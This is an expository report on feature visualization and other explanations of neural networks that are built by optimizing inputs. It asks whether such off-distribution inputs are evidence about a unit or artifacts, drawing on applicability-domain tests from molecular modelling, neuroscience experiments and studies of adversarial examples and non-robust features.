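# Applicability-domain tests for explanations built by optimizing inputs

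## How explanations are built by optimizing inputs

An applicability-domain test checks whether a new case resembles the data used to build a model closely enough to trust the model's answer. Chemists developed these tests for statistical models that predict the properties of molecules. A related problem arises with neural networks, because some explanations of them consist of an image or a text that a search algorithm constructed to strongly activate some part of the network. Such an input may resemble nothing in the network's training data, and then it is unclear what the response to it shows about ordinary use. No published study appears to have applied the chemists' tests to these explanations, so much of the case for or against doing so rests on reasoning rather than measurement.

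In this report, a *unit* is the part of the network that an explanation is about: a single neuron, a channel (a set of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in an image), a learned direction in a layer's activations, or the score for a class such as "golf ball". A *natural input* comes from the distribution that supplied the training data, or from the distribution of inputs the network receives in use. An input is *off-distribution* if it differs from natural inputs by some stated measure. *Activation maximization* is the search for the input that most strongly activates a unit, and a *feature visualization* is the resulting image, shown as an explanation of the unit. An *optimized input* is anything this kind of search produces.

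An alternative to optimizing an input is to look through a dataset for the images that most activate a unit. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) describes this as standard practice for learned features in vision models, but also shows its weakness. Two features can respond to nearly identical photographs, one to the presence of a pattern and the other to its density. Gu and colleagues gave a language model the top images for a feature and asked which of two closely similar new bird photographs would activate the feature more. For one vision model, the answer was right 66.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Optimization can in principle do better. The top photographs for a unit that responds to fur will also contain eyes and grass, but optimization favors grass only if grass raises the activation. The main reason to optimize, according to *Feature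 Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), is that it separates the causes of a response from things that merely accompany those causes.

### Gradient ascent from noise

The search maximizes the unit's activation minus a penalty:

x* = arg max over x of [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

Here a(x) is the unit's activation on input x, R(x) is a penalty that grows as x becomes less like a natural image in some chosen respect, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) describes the full procedure and applies it to a unit tied to the class "golf ball" in a small image classifier. The search starts from random noise. The computer runs the image through the network to get the activation, then works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, which is how fast the activation would rise as each pixel's value rose. It adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image and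 repeats the process. Training a network uses the same calculation but changes the weights instead of the images. In Flovik's example, circular shapes appear first, followed by the texture of a golf ball.

For a unit in the first layer, the input that maximizes activation has a closed form. The unit's activation is a weighted sum of the pixels, w·x, plus a constant. If the image's norm is fixed at ‖x‖ = ρ, the maximum is at x* = ρw/‖w‖, the unit's weight pattern scaled to that norm. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues pointed this out in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), the report that named activation maximization. Beyond shaping w, the training data have no effect on x*, so for a given w the result is the same however often the pattern occurs in natural images.

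Deeper units have no such formula, and gradient ascent can stop at a local peak. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit in networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images. To their surprise, most starts ended in roughly the same pattern. The networks had three layers and the images were at most 28 by 28 pixels, so the finding is weak evidence about larger models.

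### High-frequency patterns and their remedies

Without a penalty, the search on a modern image classifier mostly returns something like coloured static, with values that jump from one pixel to the next, yet the unit responds strongly to it. Careful tuning of the step size does not fix this. Olah and colleagues wrote that nobody fully understands why these patterns form, but they traced an important part of the cause to the way networks shrink images. Many layers slide a small filter across the image in jumps of more than one pixel. With a filter three pixels wide and a jump of two, every second pixel falls under two positions of the filter and the pixels between fall under only one. The gradient is then uneven from pixel to pixel, and each step of the search adds a faint checkerboard to the image.

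Many small changes to an input can also add up to a large change in activation. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. If the activation changes at a rate of 0.001 for each value, shifting every value by 0.01 in the direction that increases the activation raises it by about 1.5, and a viewer would hardly notice the shift. As Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, natural images have most of their variation at low frequencies. The gradient often has large components at high frequencies, so following it moves the input away from natural images. Adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a classifier go wrong, exploit the same sensitivity.

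The oldest remedies penalize roughness. Flovik's method includes the image's total variation, which sums the size of the difference between each pixel and its neighbours below and to the right. This sum is zero for a flat image and very high for static. Blurring the image slightly at every step has much the same effect. Both methods also suppress legitimate fine detail, especially edges.

Another approach is to transform the image randomly before each step. Olah and colleagues shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5% and rotated it by up to 5 degrees. A pattern that excites a unit only when it lines up exactly with the filter grid loses its effect after a one-pixel shift, while a dog's ear keeps its effect.

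Another approach describes the image as a sum of waves and lets the search adjust the waves instead of the pixels. Olah and colleagues rescaled the waves so that all frequencies carried equal energy, which makes fine detail grow more slowly. Strictly, this changes the path the search takes but not the location of the maxima, and Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also leads it to different results. A later method, MACO, constrains the image by fixing the strength of each frequency at its average for natural images, so the search can only shift the waves relative to one another.

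Generative priors go furthest toward realism. A second network, trained to produce realistic images, generates the picture, and the search adjusts only that network's input. The results look like photographs, but Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) object in *VITAL* that nobody can tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. They match the statistics of real images instead. Similarly, Bladon and Bent (2026) warn in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* that a face in the result may reflect a generator that is good at faces. Because of the same trade-off, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, sample images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, instead of searching for one extreme image.

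Olah and colleagues place all these methods on a spectrum from unpenalized search, which produces adversarial examples, to retrieving images from the dataset. Methods closer to the dataset end give more realistic images but bring back some of the misleading correlations that the search had removed.

### From hidden neurons to sparse features

Researchers knew from the start that the search could produce inputs unlike the training data. Erhan and colleagues noted that nothing kept the pixel values of their results within the range of the training images. They tried to enforce that range for digits, but the pictures got worse. They decided that the constraint might not be necessary, since they wanted something like a filter, not a plausible digit. Their networks had been trained without labels; Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman extended the method to image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional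 Networks* (2013). Most of the remedies above date from the next few years. By 2017, Olah and colleagues had published visualizations for every channel of GoogLeNet, a large classifier of the time. They also found neurons that made little sense individually, including one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

Such mixed neurons are one reason much current work uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of many learned directions, only a few of which are active for any given input. Each direction, usually called a feature, can then be used as the unit, as in Flovik's golf-ball example. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan and colleagues (2025) trained a single set of 6,144 features for three vision models at once and optimized a separate image for the same feature in each model. For one feature that responds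 to curves, the image for DinoV2 had much larger curves than those for the other two models. For another, which responds to brown grass in photographs, some of the optimized images contained birds. The researchers take this as a hint that animals also influence the feature, which may be right, but the images alone cannot confirm it. In biomedicine, *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies the wave-based form of input optimization to a network that analyses images of patients' neurons.

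Text is harder to optimize because words do not change by small amounts. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, search for short prompts that activate features of the language model Gemma 2 2B by swapping words and word fragments, partly guided by the gradient. The text counterpart of a naturalness penalty is a fluency penalty, which grows as a language model assigns the prompt a lower probability. In tests with an older search method on 50 mostly difficult features, heavier penalties led to weaker activations, and a moderate penalty did not make the prompts noticeably easier for human raters to interpret. Among the unpenalized prompts, many of them gibberish, those with higher activation tended to get better ratings (a correlation of 0.645). The three raters, one of them an author, could see the feature's explanation and its top dataset examples, so they were judging whether a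 known pattern was present, which is easier than discovering it. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that unnatural inputs are uninformative.

### Counterfactuals and optimized baselines

A *counterfactual explanation* is a changed version of a particular input, found by search, that alters the model's output. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to a 22-year-old who earns 30,000 a year and has held her job for two years. The search typically minimizes

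L(f(x′), y′) + λd(x, x′)

where the first term measures how far the model's output on the changed input x′ is from the desired output y′ (approval), and d is the distance between the changed application and the real one. The answer might be an income of 34,000, which tells the applicant something useful. It might also be ten years in the job, which would have her employed at twelve. Both can be small changes by the chosen distance, so starting from a real case does not guarantee a realistic result. With images the same formula can return an adversarial example.

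Optimized inputs are also used in tests of other explanations. An attribution map scores each pixel by its importance to a prediction. The usual check, called Deletion, replaces the highest-scoring pixels first and records how fast the prediction weakens. The replacement, which can be black, grey, noise or a blur, is called the *baseline*. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images and found that their ranking depended heavily on the baseline. It also proved that this happens even for a linear model. Setting a pixel to zero changes the output by the pixel's weight times its value, while adding noise changes the output by an amount that depends only on the weight, so the two baselines rank different maps highest.

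They argue that a good baseline should remove information while keeping the image close to the training distribution. Existing baselines achieve one at the expense of the other. For example, software that fills the gap with plausible scenery keeps the image natural but can restore the evidence. If a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, the software will fill the gap with more snow. Their method reverses the goal of feature visualization. It fixes the strengths of the frequencies, as MACO does, and searches for an image that brings the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. By their measurements, this gives a better trade-off than the fixed baselines.

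Their off-distribution score is the distance, in the network's activations, to the nearest training image. The paper comes closest so far to applying a chemist's domain test to an optimized input. However, as Picard and colleagues observe, an image with all-zero activations would lie no further from the training data than the length of the shortest training activation vector. The search target therefore caps the score. A low score shows that the search succeeded, but it is weak evidence about whether the image resembles a photograph.

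### Models of molecules

Chemists have faced a version of this problem with *QSAR* (quantitative structure-activity relationship) models, which predict a property of a molecule from its structure. The model's inputs are *descriptors*, numbers that summarize the molecule, such as its weight, its count of certain atoms, or log P, which measures how much more readily it dissolves in an oily liquid than in water. For example, a model of toxicity to fish, fitted to simple alcohols, might be log(1/LC50) = 0.9 × log P + 1.1, where LC50 is the concentration, in moles per litre, that kills half the fish, and the coefficients are rounded and illustrative. Hexanol, a simple alcohol, has a log P of about 2.0, so the model predicts 2.9, which is an LC50 of roughly 130 milligrams per litre. The same equation will return an equally precise number for a pesticide that attacks the nervous system, with no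 indication that the number is worthless. Chemists therefore define an applicability domain, the region of descriptor values within which the model's predictions have a stated reliability.

A neural network returns a number for any input, and activation maximization searches for an input that makes that number as large as possible. Bladon and Bent ran the search on a network that predicts brain-scan responses, with the brain's face area as the target. All five runs produced recognizable pieces of faces, such as eye-like regions and the ridge of a nose. The best image also produced a predicted response about four times as large as a photograph of a face did (0.339 against 0.080), though they compared it with only one photograph. The facial features suggest that the network has learned something true about that region, but the size of the response suggests that the search found an image unlike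 any photograph. If a search can leave the training data, it is unclear what its result shows about the unit's behaviour on the inputs it normally receives.

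## When an optimized input is evidence about a concept

An explanation of a unit should help someone predict what the unit will do. Suppose a person sees pairs of new photographs and tries to pick the one in each pair that activates the unit more. If she gets 50% right at first and 70% right after studying an optimized image, the image has taught her something about the unit's behaviour on natural images. Let E₀ be her average prediction error on new natural inputs, and E₁ the same average after she has seen the optimized input x*. Then x* is *concept evidence* if E₁ < E₀. It is an *artifact* if its strong effect on the unit depends on properties that do not govern the unit's response to natural inputs.

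The result depends on what the viewer knew beforehand. An optimized image that only repeats what the top ten photographs showed adds nothing for a viewer who has seen them. A failed prediction also does not prove that the image is an artifact, since the viewer may have misread it.

A unit with two inputs shows how an artifact can arise. Let its activation be a = x₁ + 10x₂. The input of length 1 that activates it most strongly is about (0.10, 0.995), and x₂ supplies 99% of that activation. Suppose that in natural data x₁ and x₂ vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. Then x₂ accounts for about 1% of the variance in activation. A person who looks at the optimized input will see almost nothing but x₂, and if she ranks new cases by x₂, her ranking will have a correlation of only 0.10 with the activation. If x₂ also has a standard deviation of 1, it accounts for 99% of the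 variance, and the same optimized input is excellent evidence. The optimized input mainly reflects the property the unit is most sensitive to, while the unit's ordinary behaviour also depends on how much each property varies.

A computer would do better than the person even in the bad case. It could multiply each new input by the optimized one, number by number, and add up the results. For a linear unit, this sum is exactly proportional to the activation. The same optimized input can therefore mislead a person while still being evidence for a computer, so any study has to state who or what makes the predictions.

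Neither definition mentions whether the image looks natural or fools people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes experiments on how people react to images that fool networks. In one, slightly altered pictures misled people who saw them only briefly. In another, Zhou and Firestone showed people nonsense images and asked which label a computer had given each one, and people guessed well above chance for most of the images. Evidence about a concept has to improve predictions about images that were not optimized, but the second experiment measures how well people can guess the response to the optimized image itself.

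### From off-distribution to artifact

Written out in steps, the argument that an off-distribution input must be an artifact looks like this:

1. The optimized input lies far from the training data.
2. Training shapes a network's behaviour only near the training data.
3. So the unit's response to the optimized input has no connection with its responses to natural inputs.
4. An input whose effect has no such connection is an artifact.

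Whether the input lies far from the data depends on the measure of distance, and different measures can disagree. Even if it does, fitting the network to natural data also constrains its response to distant inputs, because it uses the same weights for every input. The claim about training would be true of a lookup table, where each entry is independent of the others. In the earlier two-input example, suppose both inputs vary by a standard deviation of 1 and the search uses inputs of length 50. It returns about (5.0, 49.8), some 50 standard deviations from the centre of the data. No natural input looks like that, but it still points to x₂, and ranking new cases by x₂ gives a correlation of 0.995 with the activation.

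Deep networks are nonlinear, and their behaviour far from the data can change in ways that training did not check. A unit's response to an optimized input far from the data may therefore be unrelated to its response to natural inputs. To show that they are unrelated for a particular unit, an argument must establish that the properties driving the unit far from the data do not drive it on natural inputs. One way to investigate this is to check whether the network processes both kinds of input along similar internal paths. Being off-distribution is thus a reason to check an optimized input. Optimized inputs can be evidence or artifacts both inside and outside the domain.

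### Optimized images for real neurons

Some of the best test cases come from neuroscience, where researchers have recorded the same neurons' responses to optimized and natural images. In *Inception Loops Discover What Excites Neurons Most*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) recorded more than 2,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex of each of five mice while the animals viewed 5,000 natural images. They trained a network to predict the responses, then used gradient ascent to find the image that the network predicted would most excite each of 150 neurons per mouse. On later days, they showed these images to the mice and recorded the same neurons. The network's predictions for the optimized images had an average correlation of 0.68 with the recorded responses.

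In one mouse, Walker and colleagues also searched 5,000 new natural images for the patch that most excited each neuron, after matching the patches to the optimized images in size, position and contrast. The best patches closely resembled the optimized images, with the same kinds of corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. Judged by appearance, the optimized images therefore lie inside the domain. They are probably evidence too, because someone who had seen a neuron's optimized image could have picked out a patch that excites it. This is an inference from the resemblance, since Walker and colleagues did not score any such predictions.

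The same images lie near or beyond the edge of the natural range when measured by strength of response. The optimized image drew a stronger response than the best natural patch in 114 of the 150 neurons. This difference was statistically significant in 52 of them, while the patch drew a significantly stronger response in 11 neurons. On average, only about two of the 5,000 patches produced more than three quarters of the activation that the optimized image produced. Closeness in pixels can differ from closeness in response. In later work on the same brain area, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* compared varied images that kept a neuron active with synthetic controls that were closer to its optimum in pixels. The closer images produced only 55% of the response.

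Biologists knew of effective but unnatural stimuli long before neural networks. In Niko Tinbergen's experiments, herring gull chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a parent's head. The rod doesn't look like a gull, but its colour and contrast exaggerate those of the red spot on a real bill, which guides the chicks' pecking. Ethologists call such a stimulus supernormal.

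Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, came close to directly testing whether an optimized input is evidence about a concept. They showed macaques pictures from an image generator that turns 4,096 numbers into a picture. Each experiment began with 40 grey textures. After each round, an algorithm kept the ten pictures that made the chosen neuron (or small group of neurons) fire most and made 30 new ones by mixing and mutating the numbers behind the pictures. Over as many as 250 rounds, firing in response to the synthetic images changed significantly in 45 of 46 experiments on six monkeys, and it almost always increased. The strongest responses to synthetic and natural images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the response to the synthetic image was stronger in 24 of them. The pictures were far from realistic. For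 one neuron, which responded most to monkeys' faces and torsos among 2,550 natural images, the search repeatedly produced a brown shape topped by a pinkish blob with dark spots.

Ponce and colleagues then used the final image from each neuron's search to predict that neuron's responses to photographs. From one of two large collections (about 60,000 and 100,300 photographs), they chose the ten photographs most similar to the image, ten of middling similarity and the ten least similar, as measured by the activations of an artificial network. They showed these to the same neuron in the same session. The most similar photographs excited it most, and each step down in similarity lowered the response by a median of 5.7 to 21.1 spikes per second, depending on the monkey. So an image outside the domain did help to predict responses to new natural inputs. The test was coarse, with three or four searches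 in each of three animals. It also did not compare these predictions with ones based on photographs found by searching a dataset for the neuron's strongest responses, so it does not show that the synthetic image adds information to such a search.

However, a good account of a neuron's responses to synthetic images can fail on ordinary ones. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and their colleagues used a network to synthesize images for neurons in V4, a middle stage of the macaque visual system. Ren and Bashivan (2024) reanalysed the recordings in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*. They fitted a model, based on the activations of a standard image network, to the responses to naturalistic images, which were rendered objects on random photographic backgrounds. It predicted 85% of the recording sites well (a correlation above 0.6) on new naturalistic images, but only 38% on the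 synthetic ones. When they fitted the model to the synthetic images instead, its predictions hardly transferred to the naturalistic ones. This does not contradict Ponce and colleagues, because a statistical fit to many images is more demanding than picking out one shared feature.

### Unrecognizable images and borrowed birds

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images for a network that classifies handwritten digits. They started from random pixels, made random changes, and kept the images that raised the network's confidence in a digit. In fewer than 50 generations, every run produced static that the network classified as a particular digit with at least 99.99% confidence. Real digits differ in their strokes, and the static has no strokes that a person could recognize, so it is very likely both outside the domain and an artifact. Nguyen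 and colleagues suggest this happens because a classifier only has to divide up the space of possible images. The region it assigns to "3" can be far larger than the region that real 3s occupy, so the search can end far from any real 3.

Other images in the same study are harder to dismiss. With a method that favours regular patterns, the search on AlexNet, a classifier of photographs, reached a median confidence of 88% across 1,000 classes. People would not have recognized the objects, but the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues also gave the images to a second AlexNet that differed only in its random starting weights. It gave the same top label to 64% of them on average, but both networks were at least 99% confident about only 6%. Agreement on labels fell to about 20% between AlexNet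 and a network of a different design. A second model trained for the same task and used to test whether an optimized input's effect carries over is called a *control model*. The partial agreement suggests that some of what the search found reflects the classes and some reflects one network's weights. This evidence is not conclusive, because two networks may share a fault, and a quirk of a single network may still govern how that network handles photographs.

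Realistic images can mislead as well. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran two searches at once for the same recording sites in macaques, one with a generator of photorealistic objects and the other with a generator of textures. At one site, the first search produced a bird-like creature on grass and the second a brown curved surface, and the two images made the site fire about equally. Both contained a curved edge, which formed the bird's neck in one image and stood almost alone in the other. The photorealistic generator tends to produce object-like images whatever the target, as it did when Wang and Ponce used it to reconstruct random photographs.

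Someone who saw only the bird would probably call this a bird detector and then make poor predictions about other photographs of birds. The image passes for natural, but much of its content comes from the generator. The curve in the image is still evidence and only the conclusion about birds is wrong, so it makes sense to call particular properties of an image artifacts, as well as whole images. The best-known adversarial example, which Buckner also discusses, is a clearer candidate for an artifact inside the domain. When an invisible pixel pattern was added to a photograph of a panda, a classifier labeled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The altered picture is very close to a real photograph, and its effect depends entirely on the added pattern. It is hard to say, though, whether that pattern is really an artifact.

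### Non-robust features

Suppose each pixel in a set of 10,000-pixel images is assigned a plus or minus sign, in a fixed pattern that looks like static. In pictures of cats, pixels with a plus sign are on average 0.02 brighter and pixels with a minus sign 0.02 darker, and in pictures of dogs the reverse is true. Each pixel also varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, so no single pixel is useful for telling the animals apart. But a unit that multiplies each pixel by its sign and adds the results averages about +200 for cats and −200 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of the total identifies the animal about 98% of the time. Shifting every pixel by 0.04 against the pattern, a change too small for anyone to notice, turns the average cat's score into the average dog's. The optimized input for this unit is the static pattern itself. It looks like an artifact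 to a person, but a computer can use it to predict the unit's responses to natural images exactly.

The pixels in this example are invented, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that real datasets contain patterns of this kind. They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

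E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

and it is robustly useful if

E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0,

where δ ranges over the small changes that an attacker may make. A *non-robust feature* is useful but loses its usefulness under attack. In the cat and dog example, the average of y·f(x) is about 0.89 before the attack and −0.89 after it.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether networks learn such features. Each training image was changed very slightly until a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen wrong class, and was then labelled with that class. A picture that any person would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained from scratch on only these images was then tested on ordinary images with correct labels. It got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and 87.9% on a reduced version of the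 larger ImageNet collection, compared with 95.3% and 96.6% after normal training. In another version, every dog was given the same wrong label, and likewise for each other class, so the visible content pointed the new network to the wrong answer. It still got 43.7% and 64.4% right.

One alternative explanation is that the small changes included faint traces of ordinary, visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this for the images with randomly chosen labels and found that such traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the accuracy. That is a substantial share, but it leaves most of the effect unexplained, and leakage is a weaker explanation where the visible content pointed to the wrong class.

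If a network relies on patterns that people cannot see, a feature visualization penalty that makes optimized images look natural will hide part of what the network uses. A domain test that rejected every image resembling static would do the same. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that an explanation cannot be both faithful to such a network and meaningful to people unless developers change how they train the network.

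### Buckner's theory of artifacts

Buckner accepts that the experiment rules out a purely random origin for these patterns, but denies that useful patterns must therefore be real properties of the things in the picture. A lens flare helps locate a light source, though much of its shape and colour comes from the camera. A finite sum of smooth waves that approximates a sudden jump overshoots beside it. This overshoot, the Gibbs phenomenon, shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height. Buckner calls such by-products of processing "artifacts" and argues that researchers need a theory of how deep networks produce them.

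Buckner also warns against dismissing whatever people cannot see. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that most people cannot. His warning relates to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which "grue" means green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is then grue as well as green, so the observations alone do not explain why people expect the next one to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had fitted the human sense of similarity to properties that matter. Buckner replies that this gives people some reason to trust their own categories, but no reason to think that a network could not find others that predict better.

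Buckner's definition of an artifact differs slightly from the one at the start of this section. For example, a unit might respond to lens flares in ordinary photographs. An optimized image full of flares explains this unit well and is concept evidence, because it helps predict the unit's responses. Buckner would still call the flares artifacts because they are not part of the scene.

Buckner proposes three ways to make progress. First, researchers could classify the patterns and trace each type to its cause, as they traced checkerboards to the spacing of a network's filters. Second, they could look for the same pattern with very different methods, although he admits they would first need to know which differences between methods matter. Third, they could intervene, because one thing can predict another without affecting it. For example, flickering sunlight in one German forest regularly gave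 Buckner a visual migraine, so the migraine predicted the forest perfectly, but treating it would not have changed the trees.

Philosophers do not seem to have published a direct reply to Buckner, but work on the original experiment bears on his proposals. He borrows part of his classification from *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, also by Goh, which describes a type of feature that mixes a robust, useful signal with a fragile, useless one. Buckner sees little reason for science to keep such mixtures. Ilyas and colleagues had already answered that mixtures cannot explain their results, since a network that learned only from these would not have generalized to natural images. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that do not fool other networks, and a new network learns nothing useful from them. *Adversarial Samples Are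 Not Created Equal* (2026) describes such cases as blind spots of one set of weights. Inputs with quite different origins can therefore look equally meaningless to a person.

Buckner's test by intervention can be applied to optimized inputs with little change. A researcher could add the suspect pattern to natural photographs at the strength it normally has there, remove it from photographs that contain it, and record the unit's response each time. If the response hardly changes, the pattern does not determine the unit's response to natural inputs, even if the optimized image excites the unit strongly. The main difficulty is that editing can push a photograph off-distribution, as replacing pixels does in the Deletion test, so the edited photographs need checking too.

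## Whether networks process optimized inputs as they process natural ones

An optimized image may activate a unit for reasons that play no part in the unit's response to photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) designed networks in which this happens, compared an ordinary network's activations for optimized images and photographs, and proved that a function's extreme points reveal little about the rest of it.

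### Networks with misleading visualizations

Geirhos and colleagues altered Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet) so that a unit that responded to feathers in photographs could have a donut or the Mona Lisa as its feature visualization. In one version, every unit in the last layer had a visualization from another class. The network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only slightly, from 69.146% to 68.744%. With a different technique, they gave all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50, a later image classifier, nearly identical visualizations without changing the network's accuracy.

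The donut is clearly an artifact, since donuts do not affect how the altered unit responds to photographs. Testing the network on photographs, even unusual ones, would not expose the problem. On 5,878 pictures of things outside ImageNet's classes, the altered Inception-V1 gave the same label as the original 98.62% of the time, and the altered ResNet-50 always did. The misleading behaviour is confined to inputs that the search can reach but that lie outside the range of photographs.

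The result shows that a convincing picture and good accuracy are not enough to rule out this effect, but since someone made these changes on purpose, it does not show that ordinary training ever causes it. Some researchers have proposed feature visualization for auditing models, but Geirhos and colleagues conclude that it is unreliable for an auditor who did not train the model.

They also trained a small classifier to tell feature visualizations from natural images. It was 99.49% accurate on images it had not been trained on, including visualizations taken partway through the search. It did just as well after they switched off the random shifts and rotations that the search normally uses, which changed the visualizations considerably. Detecting that a visualization is off-distribution is therefore easy. But the classifier labels practically every visualization the same way, so it cannot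 separate the informative ones from the misleading ones. A domain test that only reproduced these labels would correctly identify off-distribution inputs but would not help in judging explanations.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether unaltered networks have a similar problem by comparing how Inception-V1 processes photographs and visualizations. They chose units in the last layer because it is known what each one should respond to. The "airliner" unit, for example, should respond to airliners. Photographs of airliners share features such as wings, so they should activate some of the same neurons in earlier layers. A good visualization of the unit should activate those neurons too.

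The comparison takes two images and one layer at a time. For each image, a program ranks all the neurons in the layer by their activation, then computes the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's rank correlation). The correlation is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Averaging over many pairs of images gives three numbers for each layer: s_same for two photographs of the same class, s_diff for two photographs of different classes, and s_vis for a photograph and a visualization of the same class. The normalized similarity is

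(s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

The score equals 1 if a visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does. For example, with hypothetical values of 0.30 for s_same, 0.20 for s_diff and 0.21 for s_vis, the score is 0.1.

In the first two thirds of the network's layers, the normalized similarity was close to 0, meaning that a visualization of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza was. The similarity rose in the last third. Two other measures showed the same pattern.

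The study covered only one network, one visualization method and ten randomly chosen classes with ten visualizations each. Geirhos and colleagues compared a sample of the pairs of photographs, because comparing every pair in every layer would have taken about 1,800 years of computing. In layers where s_same and s_diff are close together, a small change in s_vis greatly changes the normalized value, so they left out layers where the gap was below 0.01 and smoothed the curve across neighbouring layers. The raw correlation can be above 0 even when the normalized value is 0, since photographs of unrelated things can have some activations in common.

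### Interpreting a low or high similarity

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the similarity is low simply because visualizations are off-distribution, in which case any unusual image would do as badly. They recomputed s_same and s_diff with photographs from two other collections. One contains new photographs of ImageNet's classes, on which standard classifiers lose 10 to 15 percentage points of accuracy, and the other contains only things outside those classes. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same class from either collection still resembled each other far more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs. They concluded that an ordinary distribution shift cannot explain the result, though a much larger one might.

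This control is weaker than it looks because both photographs in each pair came from the same unusual collection, and two images that are unusual in the same way can still match. Visualizations are paired with ordinary photographs, so comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would be a closer test.

It is also debatable how much differences in the early layers should count. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in low-level features, but they object that the mismatch continues into the middle layers. How serious that is depends on the purpose of the explanation. Suppose a unit for cats draws on one unit for paws and another for whiskers, and an optimized image activates both with patches of static. Activity in the late layers would then resemble the activity produced by real cats. A researcher who traced the connections would learn correctly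 that the cat unit relies on the other two. But someone who used the picture to predict responses to new photographs would look for static, which the photographs would not contain.

High similarity between optimized and natural inputs in the late layers is limited evidence that the network processes them the same way, because the search partly guarantees it. The class score is a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer, plus a constant, and the search tries to maximize that sum. The activations must therefore align with the weights to some extent, as they do for photographs of the class, whatever image pattern produced them.

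Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient. In their example, a network is trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. If a unit responds only to the grass, a realistic visualization of a cow on grass will pass the check, and a viewer will probably conclude that the unit detects cows. Any real photograph that strongly activates a unit also passes, because the network processes it as it processes other photographs.

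Passing may not be necessary either. The correlation gives equal weight to every neuron in a layer, including neurons that have no effect on the unit. If only 20 of a layer's 1,000 neurons matter to the "golf ball" unit, and a visualization and a photograph agree perfectly on those 20 but are unrelated on the other 980, their correlation is only about 0.02. Photographs of golf balls also share grass, sky and hands, which raises s_same. The main reason to optimize an image is to isolate features such as the ball's dimples, but an image that does this loses the shared background and scores lower. A low score is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it does not settle whether the image is an artifact.

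### Later checks on other methods and networks

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) appears to contain the only published repeat of the check on a different method. This method starts the search from a photograph instead of noise, and penalizes the image if its activations in a chosen layer move away from the photograph's. Averaged over all layers, the activations for conventional visualizations again correlated poorly with those for photographs of the class. The activations for the new images correlated with those for the photographs even more strongly than the photographs' activations did with each other. Without the penalty, the activations drifted towards those for conventional visualizations, so starting from a photograph was not enough.

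An optimized image can score higher than any real photograph of its class by exaggerating what the class has in common. Suppose the activations for each photograph consist of a pattern common to the class plus independent variation, and the activations for any two photographs have a correlation of r. The common pattern alone then has a correlation of √r with each photograph's activations. If r is 0.25, that is 0.5, twice as high. However, the method penalizes departures from natural activations, and the check gives higher scores to activations closer to natural ones, so the method partly optimizes for passing the check.

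*Feature Accentuation* also tested whether its images helped people choose which of two photographs strongly activated a unit. Participants were right 58.4% of the time after seeing these images, 55.9% after seeing the photographs that most activate the unit, and 50.3% with no explanation. The researchers report a significant advantage for their method, but its lead over photographs is only half the standard error of either figure. Natural processing does not seem to have improved participants' predictions much.

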